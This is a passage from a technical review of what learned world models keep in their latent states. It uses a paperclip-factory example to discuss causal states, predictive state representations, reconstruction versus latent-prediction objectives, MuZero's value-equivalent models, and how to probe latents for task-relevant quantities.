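The result is different if the arm can open the box. Opening it and looking would produce an image of twelve clips after one history and an empty box after the other, so a predictively sufficient state must distinguish the two histories, even if the planner never has a reason to open the box. However, training must cover that action. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) notes that a model trained only to predict what happened in its recordings may learn nothing about what other actions would have caused. If nobody opened the box in the recordings, a model could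 fit them perfectly even if its state lost the information about the clips.

Other objects can also preserve the count. If each clip uses the same length of wire and the spool always starts full, the wire left on it shows how many clips the machine has made. Subtracting the clips in the bin gives the number in the box, whether or not the box is welded. The model has to track the wire because it will eventually run out in view of the camera. Once somebody replaces the spool, the wire left no longer shows how many clips the machine has made in total.

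### Causal states and predictive tests

Theorists worked out this merging of histories long before large world models existed. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) studies processes that emit a series of symbols and asks for the smallest memory that predicts them as well as the entire past does. It puts two histories in the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

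$$h_1 \sim h_2 \quad\text{if}\quad P(\text{future} \mid h_1) = P(\text{future} \mid h_2)\ \text{for every future}$$

Causal states record "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". If the definition is extended to cover futures under every plan, the two welded boxes belong to the same causal state.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any other memory that predicts equally well is a refinement of the causal states, apart from cases with zero probability. It may split a causal state into smaller groups, but it never combines histories from different causal states. Every perfect predictor therefore contains any quantity that the causal state determines, but only some contain a quantity that varies within a causal state.

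A trained network can easily retain information that it doesn't need for prediction. Training usually does little to penalize surplus memory, so a large network may keep a trace of the clips that fell into the welded box simply because it once represented them falling. But later training could erase that trace without increasing prediction error, so an engineer who wants to use it has to check that it's there.

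Causal states in their original form leave out actions. Littman and Sutton (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, included them by describing the state of a system as a set of predictions about what an agent would observe if it took certain actions. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, develop the idea with a table of infinite size. Each row is a history and each column is a test, meaning a sequence of actions and observations such as "lift the lid, see clips". The entry $p(t \mid h)$ is the probability of getting the observations in test $t$ by taking its actions after history $h$. If the table has rank $k$, one can pick $k$ columns, called core tests, and compute every other column as a weighted sum of them:

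$$p(t \mid h) = p(Q \mid h)^{\top} m_t$$

Here $p(Q \mid h)$ lists the predictions for the $k$ core tests, and $m_t$ holds the weights for test $t$. Those $k$ predictions serve as the state. Littman and Sutton showed that $k$ never needs to exceed the number of hidden states in the smallest conventional model of the same system. It can be smaller than the number of hidden states in a hand-written model. If two hidden states give the same probability to every test, the second adds nothing to the rank, so the representation merges them.

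Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon's *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) gives the key idea that anyone who knows the expected outcome of every test knows everything about the state. This is true of everything the tests can register, but a reward may depend on something else. Baisero and Amato prove in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) that the reward need not be a function of the predictive state, linear or otherwise. Their counterexample is a world with many hidden states but only one possible observation, like the factory with a cap over the camera lens. Every test succeeds with probability one, so the predictive state never changes, but the number of clips in the factory still depends on how many times the agent has run the machine.

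They also give a less extreme example. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, earning a reward when it picks up a load at one end and again when it drops the load at the other. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The hand-written model has ten hidden states, one for each combination of position and load. The predictive state has only five dimensions, because carrying a load never changes what the agent sees. The agent's history shows whether it is loaded, since it must be if it visited the loading end last, but the model doesn't need to keep that information to predict observations.

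Baisero and Amato then computed the closest reward function that the predictive state could express. It gives half a point at either end, whether or not the agent has anything to pick up or drop, so it no longer describes the task. The planner found the best policy for this function, which is to walk to one end and stay there. In simulation that policy scored an average of 0.6 on the real task, compared with 4.5 for the task's best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

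The same condition failed in 8 of the 63 standard test problems examined. Six of those 8 could be solved fully, and in five of the six, planning on the approximate reward gave worse results than the true optimum. Making the state predict future rewards as well as future observations restored the best policy in every case. The agent doesn't need to see the rewards while it acts, but someone has to supply them during training, so in the factory example someone must decide in advance that paperclips matter.

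### When someone supplies the hidden states

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a system, given the history. Kim restates the standard theorem that an exact belief state lets an agent compute optimal values for any reward on those hidden states. This seems to be a stronger guarantee, and it applies even to the welded box. If one hidden state has twelve clips in the box and another has none, the belief state always assigns each its own probability, whether or not the camera will ever show a difference.

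The extra assumption is that somebody has already listed the hidden states, along with correct rules for how they change, what the sensors show and how each earns reward. Observations cannot determine this list. A description of the factory that includes the contents of the welded box gives every image exactly the same probability as one that leaves them out, so camera footage cannot favour either description. Whether a planner can pursue the goal therefore depends on what the person writing the list includes. Kim distinguishes predictive sufficiency from control sufficiency, which also requires the distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action, and states that the first doesn't imply the second.

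### Belief states inside trained transformers

According to the theory, a perfect predictor must separate histories that lead to different futures. Several groups have tested whether trained transformers, the design behind most language models, do this. They generate data from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. These models are small enough for researchers to calculate the correct belief state.

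In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol. They used linear regression to look for belief states in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the 64 activations in the last layer reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projection shrank to a point at the centre, so the pattern was not just an artifact of the regression.

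Their second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network could drop it without making that prediction worse, but it would then be unable to predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the correct beliefs, and found an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead of beliefs, it was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions. No single layer contained all of these distinctions, and the regression worked only on all the layers together, so a readout attached to the last layer alone would have missed some of them.

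These processes had only three to five hidden states. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that the 2024 experiments also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the predictions.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports results for 15 small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states, all of which came close to the best possible predictions. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.925 when the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state and 0.777 when they gave very little. But probes did about as well on an untrained transformer of the same design, and on a plain list of the last four symbols. A network with random weights still carries information about its recent inputs, and a probe can recover the belief from that. The trained transformers did contain the belief information, but a high probe score is no evidence that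 learning to predict put it there.

Larger language models are a harder test because nobody trained them on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs failed. For two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the beliefs than a linear probe could recover from the correct next-letter probabilities.

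Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the activations for the last ten letters with a different one, and the model's next prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. The models therefore use this part of their activations, at least to predict the next letter. The researchers leave open whether the models use the rest of the belief, which matters only for predicting later letters. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

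Together these experiments support the part of the theory about what information a good predictor retains. They cannot show what it discards, because the hidden state affects later symbols in all of these processes. Testing the welded box would require a hidden variable that appears in the history and then has no further influence.

### Software whose screen hides its state

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes a common case of hidden state outside the laboratory. World models for software predict the next screen of a phone or computer from the current screen and the user's next action. If the user has copied text that the screen doesn't show, a model that receives only the screen and the action cannot predict what will appear when the user presses "paste".

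To measure the problem, the researchers built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. In each pair, the current screen and the next action are identical, but a hidden difference changes the correct next screen. The hidden differences involve files moved elsewhere, copied text, the order of items in a list, and timers. A model scores a point only if it predicts both next screens correctly. Two existing world models, each with eight billion parameters, scored 0% on all four types, as expected, since they receive the same input for both situations in a pair.

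With the full interaction history, these models improved, but they got only about half of the copied-text pairs right and no more than 14% of any other type. When they were instead given the correct hidden state in a structured form, they scored between 84% and 100%. A small separate model, trained to work out the hidden state from the history and pass it on, brought the average to about 80% for both world models. The history therefore contained the answer, but the world models, which had learned to predict from single screens, could not extract most of it.

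The gains for complete agents were modest. On a general set of Android tasks, adding the recovered state raised success from 58.6% to 60.3% for one agent and from 44.8% to 47.4% for another. Most of those tasks don't depend on this kind of hidden state.

The study includes a theorem much like the one about causal states. It concerns information that, when added to the current screen, predicts the next screen as well as the full history does. The smallest such addition is determined by any other that is sufficient. The theorem covers only one step ahead, so the smallest addition has to include copied text only if pasting is among the next actions. The benchmark has a similar limit, since a pair qualifies only if the next screen reveals the difference. Every hidden fact in the benchmark is therefore one that an action can reveal, like the contents of a box the arm can open. If an app silently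 deleted a file from a remote server, and no later action on the phone could reveal the difference on screen, the case could not appear in the benchmark. A perfect predictor of screens would not need to represent the deletion either, even if the user's goal was to keep the file.

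## What a model of limited size leaves out

A perfect predictor must keep track of the clips in the open bin, because they will appear in later images. Actual world models have limited capacity and make errors, and the training objective penalizes some errors less than others. Kim describes each objective as a compression target, which sets what the latent state should retain and what it can discard. A paperclip covers only a few pixels, so a model may omit every clip in the bin from its latent state and still do well on its objective.

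### How reconstruction divides a limited number of bits

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives an exact answer for a simple case. Suppose several independent causes, such as changes in lighting, make the camera image vary. Cause $i$ contributes a Gaussian (bell-curve) component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures how much that cause changes the pixels. An encoder spends $R_i$ bits on the component, and a decoder reproduces it with an average squared error $D_i$, known as the distortion. The fewest bits that can achieve a given distortion are

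$$R_i = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

for any $D_i$ up to $\sigma_i^2$. With no bits at all, the decoder can output the component's average value, which gives a distortion equal to the variance. Each bit after that cuts the distortion to a quarter.

The best reconstruction model minimises the total distortion for a given total number of bits. Putting a price $\lambda$ on each bit turns this into a single quantity to minimise:

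$$\sum_i D_i + \lambda \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D_i$ to zero gives $D_i = \lambda / (2 \ln 2)$, which is the same for every component. Call this common level $\theta$. A component whose variance is already below $\theta$ would need a negative number of bits to reach it, so it gets none and its distortion stays equal to its variance:

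$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2)$$

This is the reverse water-filling rule. The encoder describes only components that rise above the water level $\theta$, and more capacity lowers the level.

Suppose the factory's lighting has a variance of 100, the conveyor's movement 25, and the clips 0.5. The table gives the bits for each component, rounded to two decimals.

| | Variance | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 0.1$ | $\theta = 1$, clip error counted tenfold |
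|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 100 | 3.32 | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| Conveyor | 25 | 2.32 | 3.98 | 2.32 |
| Clips | 0.5 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Total | | 5.64 | 10.13 | 6.80 |

At $\theta = 1$, the encoder uses 5.64 bits and accounts for 98% of the variation in the image, but it keeps nothing about the clips, so a readout can do no better than return the average number of clips every time. Allocating the bits differently would make the reconstruction worse. The first bit used for lighting reduces the error by 75, while the first bit used for clips would reduce it by only 0.375. The encoder stores nothing about the clips until the total passes 6.64 bits.

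Lowering the water level $\theta$ to 0.1 preserves 80% of the variation in the clips, but the total rises to 10.13 bits, of which only 1.16 describe the clips. Most of the increase goes to finer detail about the lighting and the conveyor, because a larger model trained on the same objective represents everything above the water level more precisely.

Changing the objective takes fewer bits. If the designer multiplies the error on component $i$ by a weight $w_i$, the same derivation gives $D_i = \min(\theta / w_i, \sigma_i^2)$. Giving clip errors a weight of 10 preserves the clips just as well at a total of 6.80 bits, and the clips start to receive bits once the total passes 3.32. As with labelled rewards, the designer has to choose clips before training, and must also be able to tell which errors are clip errors.

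Real networks differ from this model. A latent state of 192 real numbers has no fixed capacity in bits. How much it keeps depends on the size of the network, the amount of training, and any noise or penalties that designers add, so a network may keep a detail that the rule would discard or lose one it had room for. The causes of variation are also rarely independent. If the conveyor runs faster when the machine makes more clips, a latent state that keeps only the conveyor's movement still allows a rough estimate of the count. A world model also has to predict later images, so a small detail may matter because it leads to a large change later.

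Many models also use something other than squared pixel error. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) builds on an image encoder whose objective adds a measure of perceived similarity, which changes how much a missing clip adds to the training error. None of these differences weights an error by its effect on utility, so whether a detail survives still depends on how much it contributes to the training error, however important it is to the planner's goal.

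### Small objects in reconstruction models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that models that predict pixels may use capacity on texture and lighting. Some of the clearest examples of lost detail come from Atari games, where a few pixels can be worth many points. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) compared two world models trained on the same 100,000 frames from each game. IRIS compresses each frame into a short list of symbols from a fixed vocabulary and predicts the next list. Their own model, DIAMOND, predicts the next image directly from recent frames by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps.

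In IRIS's imagined frames of the game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again. In Road Runner, the small blue dots that earn points appeared and disappeared between frames, and in Breakout the bricks and the score were inconsistent. DIAMOND's frames showed none of these errors. Agents trained inside DIAMOND also scored higher, with 3,699 in Asterix, 133 in Breakout and 20,673 in Road Runner, compared with 854, 84 and 9,615 for agents trained inside IRIS.

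Since the agents were similar, Alonso and colleagues attribute the gains in these games to the better-preserved details. DIAMOND did worse than IRIS in some other games, such as Battle Zone, so visual detail isn't all that matters. They also note that IRIS could lose less by using more symbols per frame, much as the factory's encoder could lower $\theta$, but this would take more computation.

DIAMOND keeps a buffer of recent frames instead of a compact code, but it can lose what those frames no longer show. When the researchers trained a larger version on the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, walking up to a wall could make the model lose the scene and generate a new weapon or a new part of the map. They expected more data and a larger model to fix many of its faults, but not this one. In the factory, such a model would lose the clips in the sealed box as soon as the last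 frame that showed them left the buffer. Detail is still a concern. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, a 2026 study of Atari models, calls preserving it crucial if success in imagined play is to carry over to the real game.

Visual clutter takes up capacity that a model could use for other details. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) tested DreamerV3, a widely used reconstruction model, on six simulated control tasks. Its average return fell from 777 with plain backgrounds to 397 when a different photograph filled the background at every step.

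Islam and Huber's system, TaskSense, divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, uses the previous latent state to predict which cells matter, and dims the rest before encoding. It then reconstructs only the dimmed image. This raised the average return with changing backgrounds to 490, but with plain backgrounds TaskSense scored 708, below DreamerV3. On one running task, the filter raised the return from 286 to 531 with changing backgrounds but lowered it from 724 to 474 with plain ones. The results fit the idea that backgrounds use up capacity. However, Islam and Huber measured returns and did not check whether particular objects were missing from the latent state. Changing backgrounds could also have made the tasks harder to learn in other ways.

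A filter like this could also remove the paperclips. TaskSense learns where to look partly through inverse dynamics, working out from two consecutive images which action the agent took. On a task with a running cheetah, it attended to the legs and ignored the torso. In the factory, the same training would favour the arm and the gate over a heap of clips that nothing is moving. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal an action may differ from those that determine long-term reward.

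Another approach is to give the reward more weight during training. Dreamer models add the error in the predicted reward to the error in the reconstructed image. The image error sums over every pixel and colour channel, while the reward is a single number. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward error was about 100 times smaller as a result. When a robot had to pull up a lever, the model predicted that the lever would move with the robot even when the robot had failed to lift it, so its reward predictions were wrong.

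Multiplying the reward error by 100 corrected this mistake and made the simulation's true state easier to recover from the latent state. Across three robot tasks, agents learned from much less experience when the reward error had more weight. Removing the image error gave worse and more erratic results, because rewards alone provided too little information to learn from. Ma and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the weights automatically so that neither error dominates. It raised success rates or returns on robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points.

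This is a practical version of counting errors about paperclips ten times as heavily, but extra weight on a reward for stamps could cause the latent state to omit information about paperclips.

In many recent systems, the reward comes too late to have even this effect on the image encoder. Jha and colleagues describe a model of the same type as Dreamer 4. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers, about twenty times as many as LeWorldModel uses. The encoder learns to reconstruct images, without actions or rewards, and is then frozen. The transition function and the reward head learn from its output, so neither can use a detail that the encoder discarded.

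*CausalDreamer* re-encodes the frozen encoder's output into four groups of features, according to whether the agent can control them and whether they affect the reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average planning score on ten familiar tasks from 0.175 to 0.199. The new features may make it easier to find information that the encoder kept.

### Slow features in latent-prediction models

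A latent-prediction model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so an object's size in pixels matters less. A small clip could take up as much of the latent state as the lighting does. The model is scored on how well it predicts its own next latent state, and things that don't change are the easiest to predict.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, show how far this can go. Suppose each recording of the factory has its own pattern of stains and shadows, which stays fixed from the first frame to the last. Let $b$ be a list of pixel values from that pattern. The encoder copies $b$ from every frame, and the transition function returns its input unchanged:

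$$\mathrm{enc}(o_t) = b, \qquad \mathrm{pred}(b, a_t) = b$$

The prediction error is zero because the next latent state is also $b$. Since $b$ varies between recordings, the latent states aren't all the same, so the terms that prevent collapse are also satisfied. The total loss is as low as it can be, even though the latent state contains nothing about the arm, the conveyor or the clips.

To test whether training leads to such solutions, Sobal and colleagues made a million short videos of a dot moving around a square. The action at each step set how far the dot moved, and a noisy background covered the whole image. They trained linear probes to recover the dot's position from the latent state. When the background changed at every frame, latent prediction did at least as well as reconstruction. When the background stayed fixed within each video, latent prediction failed, while reconstruction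 still worked with noise up to one and a half times as bright as the dot. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar failure.

The actions determined the dot's movements, so a latent state containing its position could also have been highly predictable. But the model learned to encode the background instead. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashboard-camera videos might similarly learn about clouds instead of traffic.

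The argument about stains and shadows shows that a useless encoder can reach the lowest loss, but not that training favours it over a useful one. *H-JEPA* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the objective favours encoders that keep only the fixed background, without assuming a particular form of encoder or noise. Anything whose motion the model cannot fully predict adds to the prediction error, while a fixed background adds nothing. *H-JEPA* also notes that predictably moving objects, such as a clock or a fan, have the same advantage as the background. A heap of clips that shifts unpredictably whenever a new one lands is at a disadvantage, because it adds to the error.

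Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, trace the problem in contrastive methods to the comparisons made during training. These methods prevent collapse by requiring each predicted latent state to match the real next one more closely than it matches a set of others, called negatives. The negatives usually come from other videos. A fixed background identifies the video, so an encoder that keeps only the background can distinguish the real next state from all the negatives.

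The tests of this used the moving dot and real footage of a swinging pendulum. For the pendulum, the latent state had only two numbers, so it could be plotted. Without added noise, the latent states formed a ring, and the position on the ring gave the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into separate clusters, one for each video. Within a cluster, the latent states still moved as the pendulum swung, but the same angle had different coordinates in different videos, so a probe could no longer recover it. In the moving-dot tests, longer videos did not help.

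When Gulati and Nemenman took the negatives from other moments in the same video, the background no longer helped to tell the moments apart. The ring reappeared, and the probes for both the dot and the pendulum did about as well as an encoder trained directly on the right answers. Some errors remained when the noise changed over roughly the length of a video, although longer videos reduced them. The method also needs each video to show a wide range of situations. It is an open question whether a similar change would help models that don't use negatives, such as LeWorldModel.

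This solution can discard a different part of the goal. Suppose the factory has a storage bin that nobody touches during recordings, and it holds 200 clips in some recordings and 500 in others. Those clips count towards the total, but comparing moments within one recording doesn't train the encoder to distinguish 200 from 500. Comparing different recordings would have kept that difference, but also the stains and shadows, so neither choice of negatives is right for every goal.

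Inverse dynamics has a similar bias. In tests by Sobal and colleagues, it found the moving dot under every kind of noise, because the dot's movement revealed the action. It failed when the videos contained other dots that the actions did not control. Latent-prediction training can also make learned features more alike over time, which narrows the range of goals they can represent. Labels for the missing quantity can counter these biases.

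### Models that need only give the right values

MuZero and similar systems go further and train the latent state only on what helps to predict rewards and choose actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $v$ a function that assigns a number to each state $s$. A single step of planning computes

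$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts the future. A learned model gives its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

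$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

It can be wrong about everything else.

The main spool shows how loose this requirement can be. Plan A yields either 3 clips or 9, with equal probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to 3, 6 and 9 clips. These must add up to one, so two of them are free. If the model only has to give the correct average of 6 clips, then 3 and 9 must be equally likely, but the probability of each can be anything from zero to one half. A model that always predicts 6 clips would therefore be acceptable, even though Plan A never yields 6.

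Suppose a customer will accept only orders of 9 clips, so the model must also give the correct probability of reaching 9, which is one half. The probability of 3 must then also be one half, so only the true model remains. A planner trained on the average alone could have used the model that always predicts 6, and would have concluded that plan A could never fill the order.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. As policies and functions join the two sets, the set of acceptable models can only shrink. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

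$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

free dimensions in the model's transition probabilities. With ten states, three actions and three policies that together cover every action, each new function lowers this limit by 30, and ten functions bring it to zero. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no new constraint. For example, if the model is already right about the clips in the bin and the clips in the box, it is automatically right about their total. Once the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is left.

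There is also a proof that, among models too small to describe the environment fully, the one that best predicts the next state may give the wrong values even when another model of the same size gives the right ones. Training for accurate prediction can therefore waste capacity that would have been enough for the goal.

However, learning a single task does not require a model to represent every function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that only have to give the correct total future reward for each policy. Many different models can do this, even when the requirement covers every possible policy, and all of them lead to optimal behaviour for that reward. In a small world of four connected rooms, one such model gave the right value for every policy even though it predicted diagonal moves that were impossible in the real environment. A model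 could therefore be used to plan stamp production perfectly while predicting that paperclips appear and vanish at random.

MuZero's training requires even less of its model. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the loss enforces correct values only for the policy the system is currently following. When they also trained the model on the values of earlier policies, the system's median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

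### How MuZero fares away from its own policy

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how accurate MuZero's model is for policies other than the agent's own. They trained dozens of agents on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with longer sequences, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. On the two simpler tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

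These errors affect the search. MuZero normally uses a policy network to suggest promising actions, which keeps the search close to what the agent already does. He and colleagues removed these suggestions and estimated the value of each position by playing random actions inside the model, so that the results depended on the model alone. The search then failed completely on the spacecraft task and in Breakout. On the pole task it had some success, but much less than the same search using the real simulator. The policy network's suggestions therefore save time and also keep the search among actions that the model can evaluate reliably.

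A MuZero system trained to make stamps would have the same trouble if someone asked it to make paperclips. The best plans for making paperclips would probably include actions that the stamp policy seldom took, and the model's predictions are least accurate for those actions, even when it is predicting stamps.

### What MuZero's latent states contain

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives MuZero's loss as the sum of its errors in predicting the policy, value and reward at each imagined step. No term compares the latent state with the next image. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plots the latent states for a task in which a car has to get up a hill, and finds that states with similar values lie close together. In that task, states with similar values are also only a few actions apart, so the plot cannot show whether they lie close together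 because of their values or because few actions separate them.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder meant to turn its latent states back into images. They used two board games, Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games. For positions like those in recent training games, the decoder placed the stones correctly on the Go board. In Breakout it reproduced most of the scene but left out the ball, and in Ms. Pacman it blurred the ghosts. In every game, it reconstructed positions typical of early training less well.

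Imagined states lost more detail than the current latent state. Board positions stayed clear several moves ahead but were blurred after twenty. In the Atari games the errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects, and the decoded images became much less accurate beyond five steps, the longest prediction used in training. A readout that works on the current latent state may therefore fail on the imagined states the planner compares.

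The difference between Go and Breakout is what reverse water-filling would predict. MuZero receives a Go position as grids of ones and zeros, with one entry for each point on the board, so a missing stone is a large error. A missing ball in Breakout is a small one, because the ball covers only a few pixels of a 96 by 96 image. Guei and colleagues also trained the decoder along with the rest of the system, and reducing its error favored latent states that kept visible objects. An ordinary MuZero, trained without a decoder, may keep fewer of them.

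Yet the Breakout agent with the decoder averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of an agent without one, and it probably could not have scored so well with no information about the ball. The decoder may instead have failed to draw a ball whose position was in the latent state, because leaving out a few pixels adds very little to the decoder's training loss.

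## Measuring whether a quantity can be read from a latent state

Recovering a quantity depends on the readout as well as the latent state, as the ball missing from the decoded Breakout images suggests. A useful test therefore has to specify both.

### Information that a readout can use

Suppose an engineer encrypts every latent state of an accurate factory model. The encryption can be reversed with the key, so the encrypted vectors still contain all the information the originals did about the number of clips in the open bin. But without the key, a readout small enough to run inside a planner could do no better than return the average count every time. In ordinary information theory, the two sets of vectors are equally informative, because information is defined by what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out.

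Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a chosen class of readouts, $\mathcal{V}$. Each readout $f$ takes a latent state $z$ and assigns a probability to every possible value of the utility $U$. The class might contain all readouts that use weighted sums, for example, or all neural networks of a certain size. The surprise of a readout is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The uncertainty that remains after reading $z$ is the average surprise of the best readout in the class:

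$$H_{\mathcal V}(U \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} E\big[-\log f[z](U)\big]$$

Without a latent state, the best a readout can do is give the same probabilities every time, which leaves an uncertainty of $H_{\mathcal V}(U)$. The $\mathcal{V}$-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(z \to U) = H_{\mathcal V}(U) - H_{\mathcal V}(U \mid z)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary measure, under which a quantity can be present even if no practical function can read it. With a narrower class, the same formula measures how readable the quantity is by functions in that class.

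Suppose two entries of the latent state are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the sealed box contains clips exactly when the two entries match. Together, the entries determine whether the box contains clips, so they contain one bit of information about it. But a readout that converts a weighted sum of the entries into a probability can do no better than always predicting 50%, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero if only such readouts are allowed. Also allowing readouts that multiply the two entries raises the $\mathcal{V}$-information to one bit.

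The $R^2$ score is a special case. For readouts that return a weighted sum with a fixed spread of error, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals the variance that the best weighted sum explains. If the count has a variance of 100 and the best weighted sum leaves an average squared error of 25, the $\mathcal{V}$-information is 75 and $R^2$ is 75/100, or 0.75.

Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power but makes the message much easier to use for prediction. An image encoder can have the same effect. A photograph of the open bin shows how many clips the bin holds, but no weighted sum of the pixels gives that number, while a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs might.

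The right class for a planner depends on practical limits. The readout must run on thousands of imagined states per decision, and it must be trainable with the available labels. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of $\mathcal{V}$-information become more accurate with more examples, but that richer classes need more examples. A very large network might therefore do worse than a small one if people have counted the clips in only a few thousand images.

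### Training a probe and checking it

To probe the factory model for the number of clips, an engineer freezes the model, runs it on recordings with known clip counts, and stores each latent state with its count. The engineer then trains a small readout, called a probe, on most of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Each recording has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so if one were used for training and the other for testing, the probe could score well just by memorizing the first.

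A low error is hard to interpret without a comparison. If nearly every recording shows about 40 clips, a probe that always returns 40 will rarely be far off. The usual control shuffles the counts among the latent states and trains the same kind of probe on the mismatched pairs. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) used this control when testing whether video-language models, which answer written questions about videos, could count 1 to 20 repetitions of an exercise. A probe of one model, Cosmos-Reason2, was off by 2.49 repetitions on average, compared with 6.57 for a probe trained on shuffled counts, which was no better than guessing.

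Comparing the trained model with a network that has random weights can show whether training made the quantity readable, which shuffling can't. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained weighted-sum readouts to decide which of two images contained more dots. The readouts were right 85.4% of the time on features from a network trained to classify photographs, and 84.5% on features from the same network before any training. Training therefore contributed little to the high score, as with the small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A planner can still use a readable quantity whether or not training made it readable.

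A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the quantity. In the exercise videos, clip length had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of repetitions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore built a predictor that used only clip length. Its average error was 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe, so length could not account for the probe's success. They also made 10,000 artificial clips that all lasted four seconds, so length gave no information about the count.

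This kind of check changed the result in a study by Cho and colleagues. They showed networks pairs of images with black and white dots and trained a readout to pick the image with the higher proportion of white. When the other image had more white dots in total, the readout was at chance (49.9%) on the untrained network and reached only 60.6% on the trained one. In further tests on 12 networks, they made the directions encoding number and proportion more alike or more distinct. This barely changed how accurately readouts recovered either quantity. But when the directions were more alike, removing those for one quantity did more damage to the readout of the other. An accurate readout can therefore depend on a quantity it isn't meant to measure. A clip counter trained only on a bin containing nothing but clips might rely partly on how full the bin looks, and fail when scrap wire lands in it.

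Probe size also needs a control. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested whether frozen video models contain information about the force a person's hand applies. Replacing a weighted-sum probe with a network of about 4.3 million parameters raised the correlation for V-JEPA, a latent-prediction video model, from 0.37 to 0.44. Giving that network more of the video didn't consistently help. The small gain suggests that force is mostly missing from the features, but a failed probe can't prove that, because a different one might succeed. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives every encoder a probe of the same design and size, so that none benefits from a more powerful readout.

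### Reading from states that the model has predicted

Ordinary probes read the latent state $z_H$ that the encoder produces from a real observation. A planner reads the predicted state $\hat z_H$ instead. For a readout $g$, the error in the planner's score is

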